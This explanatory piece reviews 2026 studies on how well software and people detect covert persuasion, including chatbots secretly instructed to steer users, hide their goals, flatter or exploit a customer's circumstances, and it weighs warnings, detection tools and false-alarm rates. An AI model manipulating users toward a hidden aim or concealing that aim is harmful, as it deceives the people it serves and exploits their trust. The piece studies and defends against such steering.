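Software is better at spotting persuasion, as long as the writer isn't hiding it. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four LLMs could tell persuasive texts from neutral ones in six languages. It used F1 scores, which combine the share of persuasive texts a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On English texts, scores were about 10% higher for persuasion that an LLM had written freely than for human persuasion. But scores fell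 by about 20% when an LLM rewrote human texts to make the persuasion subtler. Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag Message A, because it would flag all persuasion, whether or not it was unfair.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise manipulation from a customer's chat with a company's assistant. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended, then secretly instructed the model to push the other. In one case, an airline customer who said money was tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model had recommended the refund every time before it was given the hidden goal. It then recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

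Two people who labelled 300 of the replies agreed more closely on whether a reply pushed an option (a kappa of 0.90) than on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69). Detectors trained on such replies recognised exploitative ones with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. LLMs without that training averaged at most 62%.

Tracing a push to a hidden instruction was even harder. When the assistant was told to hide its goal, the detectors ranked a reply written with a goal above one written without a goal only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%.

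None of this would help much with Message B, because its fault is an omission and a detector given only the letter cannot identify what the council left out.

### How many people notice

The best evidence on human readers comes from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book to receive after the study. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted those in five ways. Afterwards they asked the participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion.

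| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% |

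People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Those who used the subtle chatbot picked one twice as often, yet the share who noticed was statistically indistinguishable from the shares in the two groups with no persuasion. The researchers recruited the labelled and subtle groups about two weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two sets are slightly less reliable than comparisons within them.

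A report of bias could also be a guess. Of the books named by people who noticed something on the search page, only 24% were actually sponsored, which is close to chance. In the subtle group the figure was 68%, so suspicions were more often correct.

The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot had attached caveats to the alternatives or described them in a flat sentence. The models chose their own techniques, so this is only an association. It still suggests that readers should pay as much attention to what a message plays down as to what it praises.

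Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and few changed their choice when asked again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a negligible 1.2 points with the search page. In the first persuasion group, about one in six of those who had kept their book switched to the cash. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they had apparently not learned everything that mattered from the labels.

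Choosing a cheap novel is a relaxed task. Residents in the middle of a quarrel may be more alert, but also more suspicious of honest messages.

### What ten readers notice between them

A group has more chances to notice covert steering than a single reader does. If each member of a ten-person group independently has a 14.6% chance of noticing subtle steering, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.854 to the tenth power, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 79%.

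False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose an honest message aroused as much suspicion as the neutral chatbot, where 10.7% reported bias. (That chatbot still listed sponsored books first, so the figure for an honest message could be lower.) At that rate, at least one of ten readers would raise the alarm about 68% of the time. If a group initially put the chance of steering at 50%, hearing that somebody was suspicious should raise its estimate only to 54%.

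A member's alarm is stronger evidence of steering if the member can say what the message is pushing. Salvi and colleagues scored people on whether they named the right books, and the average scores were 9.5% for the subtle chatbot and 3.6% for the neutral one. If we treat those scores as the shares of readers who could point to the steering, at least one reader in a group of ten would do so 63% of the time with the subtle chatbot and 31% of the time with the neutral one. An alarm of this kind would raise the group's estimate that the message is steering them from 50% to about 67%.

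Detecting covert steering depends on members judging the letter separately. If the first person to comment calls it reassuring, others may drop their doubts, and a loud accusation can make everyone see bias. Before anyone speaks, members of a residents' group could write down what they think the letter is meant to achieve and what seems to be missing from it.

### Warnings that reduced the influence

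A short warning before a political conversation with an LLM can help protect people against persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an LLM instructed to change their view on housing or another political topic. Some participants first read that LLMs can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

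The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the LLM would argue for, but this made no significant difference. Some people who read a warning may have reported less change because they thought they were supposed to resist.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a more elaborate defence, an interface that exposes tactics during the conversation. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday matter. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags under its replies naming the kind of pressure in use. They could click on a reply to highlight the relevant phrase and see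 the tactic and the aim behind it. People with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

That result shows what accurate exposure can do, but no reader could have such an interface today, because the tags came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and an LLM's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

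In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that had to rely on the text. While 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation, a second model looked for manipulative moves such as flattery or favouring one brand. When it found one, some participants saw a cartoon dog bark and display a question to consider, which they could dismiss. Participants with the dog followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% for those who had no help. In the group with the dog, 13% chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse-rated than the alternative, compared with 50% of those without help.

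Making people type an answer before they could continue did not significantly reduce compliance, and neither did a briefing beforehand. But with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The barking dog interruption did not make people better at recognising manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and the group that resisted best flagged no more of them than the group without help. The interruption may have worked by making people stop and think about their choice.

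### Warnings that changed only what people thought of the AI

Other warnings lowered people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side whatever they had done. Some participants saw a banner above the chat stating that the chatbot was AI. For others, the banner added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or added both that and a statement that this agreement had harmed people's relationships. A control group saw no banner.

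The plain AI label made no detectable difference to any of the outcomes measured. The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 SD. But people who saw them felt just as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Similarly, the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment nearly doubled the share of people who noticed bias, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been chance.

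Some influences are hard to follow even after full disclosure. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. The design can't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the extra instructions.

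Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the chatbot could read these signals. People then rated it as less persuasive, but the study found no sign that it changed their opinions any less. Because everyone learned this at the same point, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "During the chat, I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

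### Why awareness may not protect people

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons. A warning appeals to people's deliberate judgement of the chatbot, whereas flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which none of the banners reduced. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Finally, a warning may leave people thinking they now understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

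The experiments suggest another reason is that people need something to replace the advice they distrust. Someone discussing housing policy usually knows a few arguments for her own side and can rely on those. The book buyers had asked a chatbot about novels they mostly hadn't read, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. They could see that a book was sponsored, but had little basis for choosing a different one. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can't correct for its flattery without the other person's account.

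Knowing that a message is slanted also doesn't tell readers how slanted it is. A resident who learns that the council's letter is one-sided might discount it too little or too much, and she can't tell which until she finds the missing facts.

### A procedure for readers

A reader therefore needs ways to check a message as well as a reason to be suspicious. The procedure below starts with checks that one person can do in minutes and ends with checks that need other people. None of the experiments above tested it.

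1. **Identify the sender and the aim.** Find out who sent the message, who paid for it and what it wants you to do. Look up the organisation separately instead of following the message's own link. Asking a chatbot about its aim is worth a try, but a denial proves little, because the operator may have told it to hide the aim.
2. **Check the central facts.** Pick the one or two claims that would change your decision if they were false, and look for them in a source the sender doesn't control. Don't rely on a feeling that something is off, which was a poor guide in the experiments with debaters and canvassers.
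3. **Look for the missing side.** Ask what a well-informed opponent would say, then read something an actual opponent has written. Notice which options get a warning or a single dull sentence. If the message never mentions a cost, look for one.
4. **Verify any claim that everyone agrees.** Count only the people you can identify, and ask a few of them directly. Find out whether they reached their view separately or all heard it from the same place. A percentage needs a source, a date and the wording of the question.
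5. **Compare versions with other members.** Ask someone of a different age, district or political outlook to show you what they received. If the sender used a chatbot, each of you can put the same question to it and compare the answers. Different wording is harmless, but different facts need an explanation.

Message B would pass the first two checks. The third might expose it if the resident knew enough to wonder about night staffing, and the fifth almost certainly would. Message C fails the fourth check, when she tries to find the neighbours.

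How much checking a message needs depends on the stakes. A reminder about bin collections needs none, but a request for money, a signature or a vote deserves at least the first three checks. If the deadline leaves no time for them, that is a reason to ask the sender why.

People also have to respond to what they find. In the DISARM experiment, those who saw the tags still went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages. They argued with its claims in 28% and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often tended to move further towards its position, though this may be partly because people who were already persuaded had less reason to argue. A resident who replies "What are the main objections to this?" will probably learn more than one who asks whether she is being manipulated.

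### What platforms can see

Some covert steering is invisible even to a careful reader. Suppose ten accounts praise a shelter in a neighbourhood forum. A resident sees ten names and ten different reasons. The company that runs the forum can also see when each account was opened, which accounts share a device or an internet connection, and the exact time of every post. If all ten accounts were opened in the same week, log in from one device and post within minutes of each other, they probably have a single operator.

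Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. People in the same household or library share an internet connection. Real neighbours post at the same time when the council announces something, or when a residents' association asks its members to speak up. Timing is also weak evidence by itself because an operator can spread posts out. Several signs together are much harder to explain innocently.

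No single company can see a whole campaign. A forum's moderators can't tell that the helpful parent posting there is also the shopkeeper on another site. An LLM's developer can see prompts but often can't see where the text ends up. OpenAI could connect the six X accounts in the Rybar case through the prompt behind their posts, but a reader of X would have seen six apparently separate accounts. For printed letters and private messages, there may be no platform to ask, so only the recipients can compare what they received.

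Residents can report a suspicious group of accounts and ask the platform to check whether they are linked. This is better than publicly calling a neighbour a bot because of her writing style, since she may well be a real person.

### Why most alarms can be false

A platform that checks messages automatically faces a problem of proportion. Suppose 5% of 1,000 messages are covert steering, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will find 40 of the 50 covert messages and miss 10. It will also flag 95 of the 950 honest ones. Of its 135 alarms, only 30% are right:

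share of alarms that are right = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

Most of the alarms are false because honest messages outnumber covert ones by 19 to 1, not because the detector is especially bad. Even a small error rate on the honest messages produces more alarms than a high success rate on the covert ones. If half of the 1,000 messages were covert, the same detector would give 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. Researchers often test detectors on evenly balanced sets, so a detector that scores well in a paper can still give mostly false alarms in use.

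The table applies the same 5% to two real detectors. For Jiang and colleagues' detector, it assumes that the 79% accuracy holds equally for exploitative and harmless replies. For AI Watchdog, it uses the average errors in the experiment, where the detector missed about 1.3 of 10 planned manipulative replies and falsely flagged 4.4 of 18 ordinary ones. Both detectors judged chatbot replies, so the figures are only a rough guide to how they would handle letters or posts.

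| Detector | Catches | Wrongly flags | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 79% | 21% | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| AI Watchdog | 87% | 25% | 44 | 238 | 16% |

Some of AI Watchdog's false alarms may have been correct, because the chatbot occasionally manipulated people when the script hadn't called for it. But human coders found this in only about 2% of the ordinary replies, so it can't explain many of the false alarms.

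How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged messages. A person can review 135 flagged messages far more easily than all 1,000, so the invented detector would be useful for deciding where to look first. It would be a bad basis for deleting posts, because it would silence 95 honest senders to stop 40 covert ones. For deletion, a platform could use a stricter setting. One that caught half of the covert messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would give 25 true alarms and about 10 false ones.

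### The cost of distrusting everything

In the same example, readers who believed nothing would escape all 50 covert messages but would also reject the 950 honest ones, which might include a flood warning. The family in Belfast who appealed for calm met this kind of distrust. General suspicion also hurts honest senders most, because a council gains nothing by publishing its reasons and what it left out if residents treat its letter like any other.

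Warnings don't necessarily cause such distrust. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, the warning lowered general trust in AI by less than a point out of 100, which could be due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance helped them tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. In the DISARM experiment, general trust in AI fell both with and without the interface, so the cause was probably using a manipulative chatbot or learning about it afterwards.

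These trust ratings don't measure whether warned people still listen to a fair message, which is more important. Every AI that participants met in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand had instructions to persuade them, and every one in the DISARM experiment had a harmful aim. People who had stopped listening would therefore have looked well protected in both. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical.

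Researchers could test this with the two letters from the council's dispute. They could show the same warning to some readers of Message A and some readers of Message B, then compare each group with people who read the same letter without a warning. If the warning reduced both letters' effects equally, it would only have made residents doubt the council. A useful warning would reduce Message B's effect while preserving most of Message A's.
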